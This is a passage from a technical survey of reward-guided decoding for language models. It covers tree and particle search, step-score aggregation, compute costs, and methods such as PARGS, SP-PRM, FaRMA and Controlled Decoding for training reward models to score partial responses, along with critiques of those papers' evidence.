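Selection has to balance branches with good averages against branches the search has hardly tried. A common rule adds a bonus of $c\sqrt{\ln n_{\text{parent}} / n}$ to each branch's average, where $n$ is the number of visits to the branch, $n_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the prefix above it, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose one branch averages 0.6 over nine visits, another scored 0.5 on its only visit, and $c = 0.5$. The bonuses are 0.25 and 0.76, so the search tries the second branch next. If that branch keeps scoring poorly, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to the first.

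This version scores only finished responses, so an ORM is enough. The averages estimate the value of each prefix, though later visits favor the better branches, which raises the estimate. Each update requires a complete response. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* left the method out of its comparisons because sampling so many steps ahead is inefficient. A PRM can replace the rollout with a direct estimate of the value, but then the search again depends on scores for partial responses.

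Greedy best-first search also keeps a tree and always expands the prefix with the highest score. Scores must therefore be comparable between short and long prefixes, which beam search doesn't require because its prefixes grow together. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, best-first search averaged 46.0% accuracy, against 71.8% for beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search, and it finished fewer solutions than either. A likely reason is that a short prefix has few steps that could be wrong, so it can outscore a nearly finished solution.

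### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo also carries several prefixes forward together, but it aims to sample from a target distribution instead of finding the top score. Each prefix, called a particle, has a weight. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with $N$ empty particles of equal weight.
2. Extend each particle with a block of text from the base model.
3. Multiply each weight by a reward factor $\psi$ for the new text.
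4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw $N$ new particles from the old ones in proportion to weight, with repeats allowed, and make the weights equal again.
5. Continue from the second step until the responses are complete.

The fourth step, resampling, usually happens when the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, falls below a threshold, where the weights $W_i$ add up to 1. Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9, so the four particles are equivalent to about two equally weighted ones. Resampling would then make an average of 2.8 copies of the first particle and 0.4 of each of the others. Each low-scoring prefix therefore has a chance to survive, whereas beam search would always drop it.

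Weights based only on the text so far can heavily favor beginnings whose completions score poorly. Suppose that half the particles begin with C and half with D, and the two are equally likely under the base model. The first block multiplies the weight of a C particle by 4, but the rest of the response multiplies it by 0.1. For D, both factors are 1. After the first block, C holds 80% of the weight, but the products over the whole response are 0.4 for C and 1 for D, so C's correct share is only 29%. The later factors would correct this if enough D particles remained. With four particles, however, there is a 41% chance that resampling draws only C.

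The remedy is to multiply the weight by a look-ahead term, the expected product of the factors still to come:

$$L(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim p}\Big[\prod_{s>t} \psi_s\Big].$$

It is 0.1 for C and 1 for D, which gives the correct shares immediately. If the only reward factor is $\exp(r/\beta)$ at the end of the response, $L$ equals $G$, the quantity from which the soft value is calculated. A scorer that gave the exact soft value could therefore supply the look-ahead without sampling. The algorithm would have to multiply each weight by the ratio of the new $G$ to the previous one, because multiplying by the full $G$ after every block would count the early part of the response repeatedly.

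In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate the look-ahead from sampled continuations instead of training a network. To save computation, they keep the simple weights in the main loop and use the look-ahead only after resampling. If resampling has duplicated a low-reward particle, the algorithm proposes a new last block for the copy. It samples two continuations from each version and is more likely to accept the new block if its look-ahead estimate is better.

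On HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.9% with ordinary sampling, 78.7% with reward-weighted particles and 87.8% with the full method, using 16 particles in both guided runs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the look-ahead, because the run with reward-weighted particles also lacks the step that replaces duplicated blocks. It also doesn't test a PRM, because the rewards came from running unit tests, with a smaller bonus for valid syntax. Unit tests are much more reliable than a learned score, and if the same tests were used to grade the answers, the search could check its own results. Best-of-N reached 60.9%, but it ranked responses by their probability under the base model and had no access to these rewards.

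The MATH-500 results are more relevant to PRMs because a learned PRM supplied the rewards. Accuracy rose from 71.0% with simple weights to 79.0% with the full method, according to the paper's results table (the abstract gives 78.4%). The extra continuations use more tokens. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues also varied the number of particles from 2 to 128 on 82 of the HumanEval problems. The simpler version stopped improving at about 73%, so more computation alone would not have closed the gap with the full method, which reached 94% with roughly 144,000 tokens per problem.

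### Turning step scores into one score

Cinquin and colleagues compared several rules for combining a solution's step scores in Best-of-8, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a PRM from the same family. In the table, solution 1 has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and solution 2 has 0.7 at every step.

| Rule | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | Chosen | Accuracy in Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | 72.7% |
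| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2 | 72.2% |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.24 | 2 | 72.0% |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1 | 72.1% |

Using only the last score makes sense if that score reflects every earlier step. This is the case for a value model, whose final output should be the probability that the finished answer is right. If a scorer checks each step separately, a sound last line would score well despite the error in the third step of solution 1.

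Scoring a solution by its lowest step score is reasonable when one bad step ruins the solution, as in a proof. However, a single correct step mistakenly given a low score can eliminate a correct solution, and long solutions have more steps where this can happen.

Multiplying the scores treats each one as the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. Several slightly low scores then combine into a low overall score, but longer solutions incur the length penalty described earlier. If the scores are values, the product counts the same risk repeatedly. In that case, solution 2's chance of being right stays at 0.7 throughout, but its product is 0.24.

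Averaging the step scores lets good steps make up for a bad one. That can make sense if the scores measure the quality of separate parts of a text, but it is risky for a chain of deductions. If all 20 steps of a solution score 0.95, changing one score to 0.1 lowers the mean only to 0.91.

In the experiment, the differences among these four rules were not statistically significant. The sum and the maximum did clearly worse, at 67.6% and 68.8%. The sum favors solutions with many steps, and the maximum depends only on the highest-scoring step. Beam search can also rank prefixes by either their latest score or a cumulative one, but this choice made almost no difference, with accuracies of 71.8% and 71.9%.

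### What the scoring costs

A network performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. If the scorer reads one new token for each of $k$ candidates, token reweighting adds about

$$k \times \frac{\text{scorer parameters}}{\text{base-model parameters}}$$

times the base model's own cost. Rashid and colleagues estimated this in their 2024 paper for ten candidates and a DeBERTa-v3-large scorer. The added cost is 4.3 times the base cost with GPT2-large and 0.47 times with the much larger Llama-2-7B. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base cost with either model, since it writes nine extra responses. Deng and Raffel report total costs, including the base model, for 20 candidates and a GPT-2 Small scorer: 3.4 times the base cost with GPT-2 Large and 1.03 times with LLaMA 65B. A small scorer is thus almost free beside a very large base model.

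The figure for Best-of-10 excludes scoring. The reward model must process all ten responses once, which is as many tokens as the scorer processes in token reweighting with ten candidates. With scoring included, Best-of-10 adds about 13.3 times the base compute with GPT2-large and 9.5 times with Llama-2-7B.

The figures for token reweighting are too low for a different reason. They hold only if the scorer can store its work on the prefix and read just the new token. Deng and Raffel's scorer can do this because it reads from left to right, so a new token never changes its internal representation of the earlier ones. For a 128-token response with ten candidates per token, it reads 1,280 response tokens, while a scorer that starts again for every candidate reads 82,560. DeBERTa cannot reuse stored work because it reads in both directions, so each added token can change the representation of all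 the others. Its figures of 4.3 and 0.47 are therefore minimums.

Longer segments reduce this waste. In the earlier example with 16 candidates and 20-token chunks, a scorer without storage would read 17,600 response tokens over the ten rounds, 5.5 times the 3,200 that Best-of-16 requires. With storage, it would also read 3,200.

Waiting time also depends on which operations can run in parallel, not just how many there are. Best-of-N can generate all its responses in parallel, while token reweighting must run the scorer before choosing each new token. Khanov and colleagues measured a 1.9-fold increase in generation time with the language model OPT-2.7b and ten candidates. FaRMA, a best-completion scorer introduced by Rashid and colleagues in 2025, avoids separate scorer calls by scoring every possible next token at once, just as a language model computes its probabilities. On TL;DR, a dataset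 of Reddit posts to summarize, this cut the average generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

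## Reward models trained on whole responses, and retraining them on prefixes

Most reward models for dialogue and summarization learn only from comparisons of finished responses. ARGS, CARDS and many beam searches use these models to score unfinished responses. The training loss doesn't ensure that good beginnings get high scores, so these scores may be unreliable.

### What the training loss leaves open

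In 2024 Rashid and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained only on whole responses may give prefixes any scores at all. In plain steps:

1. Every finished response ends with a special token, so no prefix is itself a finished response.
2. The loss for a training pair depends on two numbers, the scores of the two finished responses.
3. Take a model that minimizes the loss and change its score for any prefix to any other number. Both finished responses keep their scores, so the loss stays the same.
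4. The altered model is therefore also a minimizer, and the training data give no reason to prefer one model to the other.

The paper expresses the same idea through token rewards. A prefix's score is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Whole-response preferences constrain only the total for the full response, so a 100-token response has 100 unknown rewards and a constraint only on their sum.

In the extreme case, a reward model could score every finished response correctly and every prefix zero. Best-of-N would still work, because it scores only finished responses. Token reweighting would do almost nothing, because the decoder would add zero to the log-probability of every candidate and so sample from the base model until the last token. In a beam search, all prefixes would tie until the final round.

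The proof shows only what the loss permits, which may differ from what training usually produces. A real network computes all its scores with the same weights, and a response missing only its last token looks much like the finished one, so the two will probably get similar scores. Experiments have to measure how much of the end can be removed before the scores diverge.

### How good the prefix scores are in practice

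Xie and colleagues took response pairs from HH-RLHF, cut both responses after the same number of tokens, and checked whether existing reward models scored the beginning of the preferred response higher. They did so in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50, where guessing would give about 50%. A perfect result is impossible because a good start can end badly and some pairs open with the same words. The formula also counts equal scores as failures, which especially lowers the figure at 5 tokens.

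The gap is wider in newer experiments with longer prefixes. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models on about 72,000 preference pairs, starting from seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The standard models picked the preferred response in 84% to 94% of held-out pairs when given whole responses, but in 48% to 60% when given only the first half of each.

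Rashid and colleagues also compared a whole-response model with human judgments of partial texts. Two people chose the more promising summary in each of 40 pairs of Reddit summaries, some of them cut short. The model's preferences matched theirs on 50% of pairs at a quarter of the length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% at full length. There were only about ten pairs per length before ties were removed, so only the broad contrast between partial and full summaries is informative.

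*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. The study scored partial HH-RLHF responses with an off-the-shelf DeBERTa reward model, which it calls a PRM although the model was trained on human preferences. On 50 prompts, the model's scores for partial responses correlated with its scores for the finished ones, and the correlation grew stronger as the partial responses got longer. If the calculation pools different prompts, some of this correlation may arise because certain prompts get low scores whatever the response. That part of the correlation doesn't help a search choose among candidates for one prompt.

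The blockwise search samples several candidates for each block of text, keeps the one with the highest score and moves on to the next block. It samples more candidates for early blocks than for later ones. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting responses with ordinary responses from the same base model. Across eight base models, the blockwise search won 73% to 80% of these comparisons on HH-RLHF, against 62% to 77% for Best-of-30 with the same budget, and it had a higher win rate than Best-of-30 with every model.

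These findings can be reconciled because even a weak score can be useful when there are many candidates. If prefix scores and final quality follow a joint normal distribution, 60% agreement on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The highest-scoring of ten candidates would then, on average, be about half a standard deviation above the mean in final quality. So whole-response models often provide some usable signal about prefixes, but this can't be assumed without testing the particular model, and there is plenty of room to improve the signal.

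### PARGS: prefixes inherit the label

All the retraining methods below learn from preference labels for whole responses, which in HH-RLHF and the TL;DR summarization data come from people.

The simplest remedy is to train on prefixes directly. PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), which Rashid and colleagues proposed along with their proof, cuts both responses in a pair to the same length $i$ and assumes that the preferred response also has the preferred beginning:

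$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w_{\le i}) - r(x, y^l_{\le i})\big).$$

Training on prefixes of every length would take a lot of compute, so the training set includes only a sample of them. For summarization, a prefix dataset the same size as the original dataset gave an average reward of 1.64. Doubling its size raised the average to 2.36, and enlarging it further didn't help.

The inherited labels are often wrong as judgments of the prefixes. A reply may start well and lose because of its last sentence. Over many pairs, however, such labels still carry information, because a beginning that usually leads to preferred responses will usually have the winning label. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the paper shows, the scores satisfy

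$$\sigma\big(r(x, u) - r(x, v)\big) = P(\text{a response starting with } u \text{ beats one starting with } v),$$

for prefixes $u$ and $v$. The probability refers to responses in the preference dataset. If responses that start with $u$ win 70% of the time, $u$ should score 0.85 more than $v$.

This win probability differs from the targets discussed earlier. Suppose a response can begin with the token *a* or *b*. After *a*, it ends with a true score of 10 or 1 with equal probability, and after *b* it always ends with 5. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with these scores, responses starting with *a* beat those starting with *b* in 50.6% of comparisons, because they nearly always win when they score 10 and nearly always lose when they score 1. PARGS would therefore learn scores for *a* and *b* that differ by only 0.02. Once a win is nearly certain, the size of the possible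 gain from *a* has almost no effect, because narrow and large wins count the same.

There is also a gap in the lemma that a more flexible network can't close. Suppose that the better response always wins, and that three openings lead with equal probability to the following qualities:

| Opening | Possible final qualities |
|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 |

P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each in five of nine comparisons. The finished responses have a consistent order, but no single score per opening can reproduce these probabilities, so minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives scores that only approximate them. Such cases may be rare in real preference data, but the lemma doesn't hold for them.

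### Why PARGS samples from a ratio of two policies

At decoding time PARGS reweights tokens in the usual way, multiplying the base model's probability for each candidate by $\exp(w\,r)$. Rashid and colleagues show how this relates to the reward-tilted distributions that reinforcement learning aims for. For each prefix length $i$, the scores define a separate distribution over prefixes of that length:

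$$\pi_i(y_{\le i} \mid x) \propto p(y_{\le i} \mid x)\, \exp\big(w\, r(x, y_{\le i})\big).$$

Dividing $\pi_i$ by $\pi_{i-1}$ leaves the base probability of the new token, times $\exp(w\,r)$ for the longer prefix, divided by $\exp(w\,r)$ for the shorter one. The shorter prefix is the same for every candidate token, so its factor disappears when the decoder rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. PARGS therefore samples the next token in proportion to

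$$\frac{\pi_i(y_{\le i} \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y_{< i} \mid x)}.$$

If both distributions came from the same distribution over whole responses, this ratio would be that distribution's exact next-token probability, but in general they don't. In the example with a and b, let the base model choose either token with probability one half, and let $w = 1$. Tilting whole responses by their scores puts 98.7% of the probability on responses that begin with a, mostly because of the completion worth 10. But PARGS chooses a with probability 50.6%, and later scores can't undo a choice of b.

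The two would match if the prefix scores were soft values, but computing those exactly requires a sum over all completions. The paper presents the ratio as a trade-off for a decoder that avoids this sum, which is fair. However, the ratio also means that the proof of a link to reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the whole response comes from the intended distribution.

### PARGS in experiments

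The main experiments used GPT2-large for summaries and Llama-2-7B for dialogue replies. A separate whole-response reward model scored 100 outputs per method, and GPT-4 compared PARGS with the alternatives. DPO and PPO fine-tune the base model itself on preferences.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Reward, dialogue | PARGS wins / ties, summaries | PARGS wins / ties, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
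| Unguided top-$k$ sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | not reported | 56% / 15% |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 73% / 0% | 49% / 11% |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | | |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 | −0.88 | | |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 55% / 0% | 36% / 11% |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | 59% / 1% | 27% / 14% |
| PPO | 2.41 | not reported | 56% / 0% | not reported |

The fairest test of prefix training compares greedy PARGS with ARGS, which also decodes greedily. In that comparison, prefix training raised the reward for summaries by about half a point and made no difference for dialogue. Even when PARGS used sampling, its gain on dialogue was statistically significant only against unguided decoding. GPT-4 preferred Best-of-10 to PARGS in 53% of dialogue comparisons and preferred PARGS in 36%.

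Best-of-N also did best on UltraFeedback, a set of varied instructions, with an average reward of 1.15 against 0.21 for PARGS and 0.01 for ARGS. In a human evaluation of 20 comparisons on the same data, PARGS beat ARGS in 45% and tied in 50%. Best-of-10 takes more computation than PARGS with these models, so PARGS can still be useful when computation is limited, but generating ten full responses works better on two of the three tasks.

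For English-to-German translation, the preference pairs consisted of machine translations and their corrected versions. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 31.7 without guidance, 29.4 with ARGS and 33.2 with greedy PARGS. Guidance seems to have made the translations worse with the whole-response model and better with the prefix-trained one. But the reported error margins are around 3.5 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

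### SP-PRM: filtering the inherited labels

Xie and colleagues, who propose SP-PRM, worry that labels inherited from whole responses teach a scorer to prefer beginnings that don't look better to a reader. They propose two requirements for a PRM. Score consistency, introduced earlier with beam search, requires the PRM to rank prefixes in the same order as the whole responses. Preference consistency requires its scores to agree with people's judgments of the partial texts.

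These requirements often conflict. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged pairs of prefixes in place of people, their choices matched the final label in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50 tokens. Ordinary reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of prefix pairs at every length. That level of agreement is weak support for substituting reward models for human judgment, but SP-PRM relies on it.

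Training proceeds as follows:

1. For each pair of responses, draw a random number $k$ between 0 and 10, so that the average is 5.
2. Draw $k$ cutting points uniformly over the length of the longer response, and cut both responses at each point. The prefixes inherit the preference label.
3. Score each pair of prefixes with a reference reward model, an ordinary whole-response model that is usually larger than the one in training.
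4. Discard the pair if the reference model doesn't also give the preferred response's prefix the higher score.
5. Train on the remaining pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, giving each the weight $1/H$.

Here $H$ measures the reference model's uncertainty. If its two scores differ by $d$, the method sets $q = \sigma(d)$ and computes the entropy

$$H = -q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

A difference of 0.2 gives an entropy of 0.69 and a weight of 1.5. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 2.7, and a difference of 5 gives a weight of 25. Differences tend to grow with prefix length, so long prefixes usually get more weight. The weight has no upper limit, so a few pairs with very large differences could dominate training unless something else limits their influence.

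The method cuts responses at random points because cutting at every token would fill a dataset of the same size with prefixes from a small share of the response pairs. On HH-RLHF with chunk-level beam search, random cutting won or tied against the unguided base model 70.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for cutting at every token.

The filter changes what the score estimates. Without steps 3 and 4, and with equal weights, the loss is essentially the PARGS loss, and the score estimates how often a beginning leads to a win. The filter removes cases where the eventual winner had an unpromising beginning, so the score then mixes how a response will end with how the reference model scores its beginning. The reference model's prefix scores come from the same kind of whole-response training that the method is meant to correct.

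### What SP-PRM improves

In the dialogue experiments, the trained model was Gemma-2B and the reference model was Gemma-7B. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged guided HH-RLHF responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to be at least as good as unguided ones. It also shows accuracy on GSM8K with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which reached 54.0% without guidance.

| Search method | Dialogue, original model | Dialogue, SP-PRM | Dialogue, no reference model | GSM8K, original model | GSM8K, SP-PRM |
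|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.7% | 55.3% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 52.5% |
| Token-level beam search | 59.0% | 61.3% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 57.0% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 66.0% | 70.3% | 62.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| CARDS | 65.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| Best-of-8 | | | | 50.5% | 61.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 67.3% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | | |

SP-PRM improved every search method in the table. The dialogue percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, for which the sampling error would be nearly 3 points, so the smaller gains are weak evidence individually. The consistent improvement across methods is more persuasive. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the one exception was Best-of-16, which fell from 69.0% to 67.0%.

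In the ablation, the version without the reference model surprisingly did worse than the original whole-response model for every search method in the table, and for five of six with the 3-billion base model. Its loss is nearly the same as that of PARGS, so this result is a reason to be cautious about simply giving each prefix the label of its whole response. The responses also became more repetitive, and one recipe for scrambled eggs ends with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." PARGS had improved summaries and left dialogue about the same, so the effect of retraining on prefixes may depend on the task, the reward model and the details of training.

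Best-of-N scores only whole responses, so better prefix scores can't explain why SP-PRM raised Best-of-64 from 70.3% to 75.0%, or why Best-of-8 on GSM8K gained 10.5 points, the largest increase in the table. SP-PRM gives the scorer additional training on task-related data, filtered and weighted by another reward model. This training probably improved its scores for whole responses too, and may account for some of the gain in the prefix-based searches. A control with similar additional training on whole responses would have separated the effect of more training from the effect of training on prefixes.

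Some of the paper's summaries are more favorable than its tables. The text reports that average reward on HH-RLHF rose by 15% to 25%. The table shows gains of 1.3% to 9.9% for the four prefix-based methods over the same searches with the original reward model, and losses for Best-of-N. The losses are unsurprising because the original reward model computes the reported score, so Best-of-N with that model selects directly for it. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the text reports 20% fewer successful attacks than with the base methods. The table shows reductions of 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, or 3% to 8% in relative terms.

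On TL;DR summaries, SP-PRM improves ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, by 0.011 to 0.014 in every comparison. But each of the twelve scores for the 3-billion-parameter model with a search method is exactly 0.0504 higher than the corresponding score for the 1-billion-parameter model. Separate experiments would almost never produce the same difference twelve times, so without an explanation, these scores are poor evidence for or against the method.

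Retraining on prefixes had a mixed effect on score consistency. The share of HH-RLHF pairs in which the models ranked prefixes in line with the final labels fell from 57% to just over 55% at 5 tokens, but rose from 60% to about 65% at 50. Part of the remaining disagreement must come from prefixes that don't yet determine the outcome, and no scorer can eliminate that part.

### Does score consistency lead to the best response?

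The theorem by Xie and colleagues, that a search with score-consistent scores finds the best response, needs another condition. As prefixes A and B showed earlier, score consistency forces two prefixes to tie whenever each has a completion that scores higher than some completion of the other. Prefixes a and b must therefore tie, because a's completion scoring 10 beats b's scoring 5, which beats a's scoring 1. A search that keeps one prefix may break the tie in favor of b, end with a score of 5, and miss the response that scores 10.

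The published proof correctly shows that no prefix can score higher than the beginning of the best response. It then concludes that the search selects that beginning, which doesn't follow when another prefix has the same score. The conclusion would hold if the search kept all tied prefixes or always broke ties correctly.

Strict score consistency would also make most openings tie, because almost any opening can continue well or badly. If all responses have the same length, the definition even allows the worst case of the mismatch it was supposed to repair, a model that scores every prefix zero, since zero is always at least zero.

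The theorem's failure doesn't invalidate SP-PRM's experimental results, because SP-PRM's training never enforces strict consistency, and the scores it learns can differ where the definition would require a tie. Without the theorem, though, those results are the only justification for the method.

### FaRMA: matching the best next token

FaRMA, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops PARGS's assumption that a preferred response has a preferred beginning. They use an example with three comparisons to show how that assumption can fail. The best response beats a second response, which beats two poor ones. Both poor responses begin in the same way as the best one. The score PARGS gives a beginning depends on how often it has a poor continuation in the dataset. The shared beginning wins one comparison and loses two, so PARGS scores it below the beginning of the second response, even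 though only the shared beginning can lead to the best response.

FaRMA aims for the best-completion score instead. Its training alternates between two losses. One is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on whole responses. The other takes prefixes of preferred responses and pulls each prefix's score $M$ towards the score of its best extension by one token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[M(x, y_{\le t}) - \max_{v} M(x, y_{\le t}, v)\Big]^2.$$

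This second loss needs no preference labels. If it reaches zero everywhere, the score of a prefix equals the score of the best full response that begins with it. In the example, a gets 10 and b gets 5, so a greedy search finds the best response. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, no prefix can score higher than a prefix of the best response. Two prefixes can tie for the highest score only if both can lead to a response with the highest score, so ties do no harm.

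An ordinary reward model couldn't use this loss in practice, because finding the maximum would require a separate run for every token in the vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000. FaRMA needs only one run because it outputs a score for the prefix with each possible next token added. This design also speeds up its decoding.

Taking the maximum can overestimate a prefix's score when the token scores contain errors. Preference labels constrain the scores of a limited set of finished responses, while the maximum covers every next token, including tokens that never follow this prefix in the data. If 50,000 tokens had a true score of 0 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4. The training loss would then pass this overestimate back to shorter prefixes. Real errors aren't independent, and the proof assumes unlimited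 data, which removes the problem, so only experiments can show how serious it is.

The main results below use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 summaries and Pythia-2.8B for 50 dialogue replies. Controlled decoding uses a value model trained on sampled completions.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes | Reward, dialogue | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
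| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

FaRMA's design makes it much faster than PARGS. For an average summary, PARGS ran its scorer 584 times and FaRMA 53 times. The evidence that FaRMA also scores better is weaker. Its lead over PARGS is about two standard errors for summaries and well within the error for dialogue. FaRMA also changes both the architecture and the training loss, and no experiment tests the effect of the best-token loss alone. In this comparison PARGS was only slightly better than ARGS on both tasks, which makes its earlier half-point gain on summaries look less general.

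CARDS, which uses a whole-response reward model, can reach higher rewards than FaRMA given more time. With a stricter acceptance threshold, it scored 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 on dialogue in 50 minutes. Those figures may exaggerate its quality. Repeated CARDS answers to the same dialogue prompt were nearly identical, and one printed answer to a question about moral guidance turns into a passage about an HIV protein. The paper leaves out Best-of-N on the grounds that CARDS had already beaten it in earlier work, so its tables don't compare FaRMA with Best-of-N, PARGS's strongest competitor among methods that leave the base model frozen.

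### Predicting the final score

Nikulkov retrains on prefixes without copying the label or looking for the best next token. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss determines the scores of whole responses. An additional term makes the score at every earlier token predict the final score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t<T} \big(r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y)\big)^2.$$

During training, this term changes only the prefix scores, so it doesn't pull the final score towards an uninformed early guess. A similar term pulls each score towards the score one token later, which smooths the sequence of scores.

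The best prediction under squared error is the average score of the responses that start with a given prefix, so the predicted score is an estimate of the prefix's value. In the example, prefixes a and b would get 5.5 and 5. This score also keeps information that PARGS loses, because the possible score of 10 raises the average for a even though responses starting with a win only about half their comparisons.

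Accuracy on half-responses rose for all seven models, while accuracy on whole responses changed by no more than about half a point. On half-responses, Qwen3 1.7B improved only from 52.3% to 57.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B improved from 51.1% to 84.7% and Qwen3 32B from 60.1% to 88.9%. The added terms have to be weighted carefully. With the final-score term alone, a weight of 0.01 gave Llama 77.9% on half-responses and 92.7% on whole ones, while a weight of 0.1 lowered these to 66.8% and 88.3%.

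These results show that the standard models' accuracy was near chance even though the first half of the response contained useful information. Dialogue prefixes of 50 tokens may not be equally predictable, because the preferred and rejected responses in the Skywork preference data that Nikulkov used may differ visibly from the start, for instance in style. The experiments tested the scores in error detection and reinforcement learning, but not in guided search.

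Nikulkov's model also learns the value of a prefix as completed by the writers of the preference dataset, who may be people or other language models. A search needs the value of the prefix as completed by its own base model.

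## Labelling partial responses by sampling their completions

The value of a prefix is the average score of the responses the base model might produce by finishing it. Developers can estimate this value by having the base model finish the prefix several times and averaging the scores. Since they score only finished responses, nobody has to judge partial ones.

### The basic procedure

1. Take a response from the base model and cut it after some token or step.
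2. Sample $N$ completions from that prefix.
3. Score each finished response, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Use the average score as the label of the prefix.
5. Repeat this for many prefixes, and train a network to predict the label from the prefix.

If three of eight completions reach the right answer, the label is 0.375. A single label is only a rough estimate of the true success probability. When that probability is 0.5, labels from eight completions have a standard deviation of 0.18. The network can average out some of this noise because it learns from many similar prefixes.

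The network is usually trained with one of two losses. One is the squared error, $(V - \hat V)^2$, where $V$ is the network's output and $\hat V$ is the label. The other is the cross-entropy used for 0-or-1 step labels, with $c_i$ replaced by the fraction $\hat V$ and $q_i$ replaced by $V$.

Squared error works with any numerical reward, while cross-entropy needs labels between 0 and 1. On average over the random completions, both losses are lowest when $V$ equals the true value, even if $N$ is 1, but they penalize errors differently. Predicting 0.10 when the true value is 0.01 adds 0.0081 to the expected squared error, the same as predicting 0.59 when the true value is 0.50. Under cross-entropy, the error near zero adds 0.071 and the error near one half adds 0.016. Cross-entropy is therefore the more natural choice for a decoder that multiplies probabilities by the score, because confusing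 1% with 10% changes the result tenfold.

The same regression can learn the quantity $G$ behind the soft value if the score in the third step is $\exp(r/\beta)$ instead of the reward $r$. Rohatgi and colleagues describe regression on sampled completions as a popular recent way to learn either quantity, but add that it learns the true quantity only with unlimited samples and a network that can represent it.

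When $N$ is 1, a finished response can serve as the sampled completion of each of its own prefixes, so a 200-token response provides 200 training examples without further sampling. Each label is then a single noisy outcome, but the same computation covers far more prompts.

### From FUDGE to Controlled Decoding

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, took this shortcut to make a frozen language model write text with a chosen property $a$, such as formality. They trained a small classifier on every prefix of a text, always with the label of the whole text. The decoder then applies Bayes' rule:

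$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, P(a \mid y_{\le t}).$$

This is the exact guide for 0-or-1 rewards derived earlier, with the classifier's output as the success probability.

Yang and Klein's most demanding test was poetry. GPT-2 Medium received the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. A rule-based checker required ten syllables in iambic meter, a rhyme and the end of a sentence. For training, they sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium. Hardly any contained a correct couplet, so they trained a separate predictor for each requirement and added the three log-probabilities at decoding time. The guided model succeeded on 44% of the couplets, a fine-tuned model on 21% and the unguided model on none. The checker is narrow, since Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time. Guidance also made the text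 less natural, raising perplexity from 44 to 71.

One of the successful lines had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. A classifier that scored only the text so far would have had no basis for scoring "pretty" higher.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, applied the idea to rewards of any size, including the scores of a preference model. They compared two ways of learning the value. The version they call CD-FUDGE samples a response from the base model and trains the score of every prefix towards the final reward with squared error. Their own version, CD-Q, trains each prefix towards the average score of its extensions by one token:

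$$\text{target}(x, y_{\le t}) = \begin{cases} \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{\le t})\, V(x, y_{\le t}, v) & \text{if the response is unfinished,} \\ r(x, y) & \text{if it is finished.} \end{cases}$$

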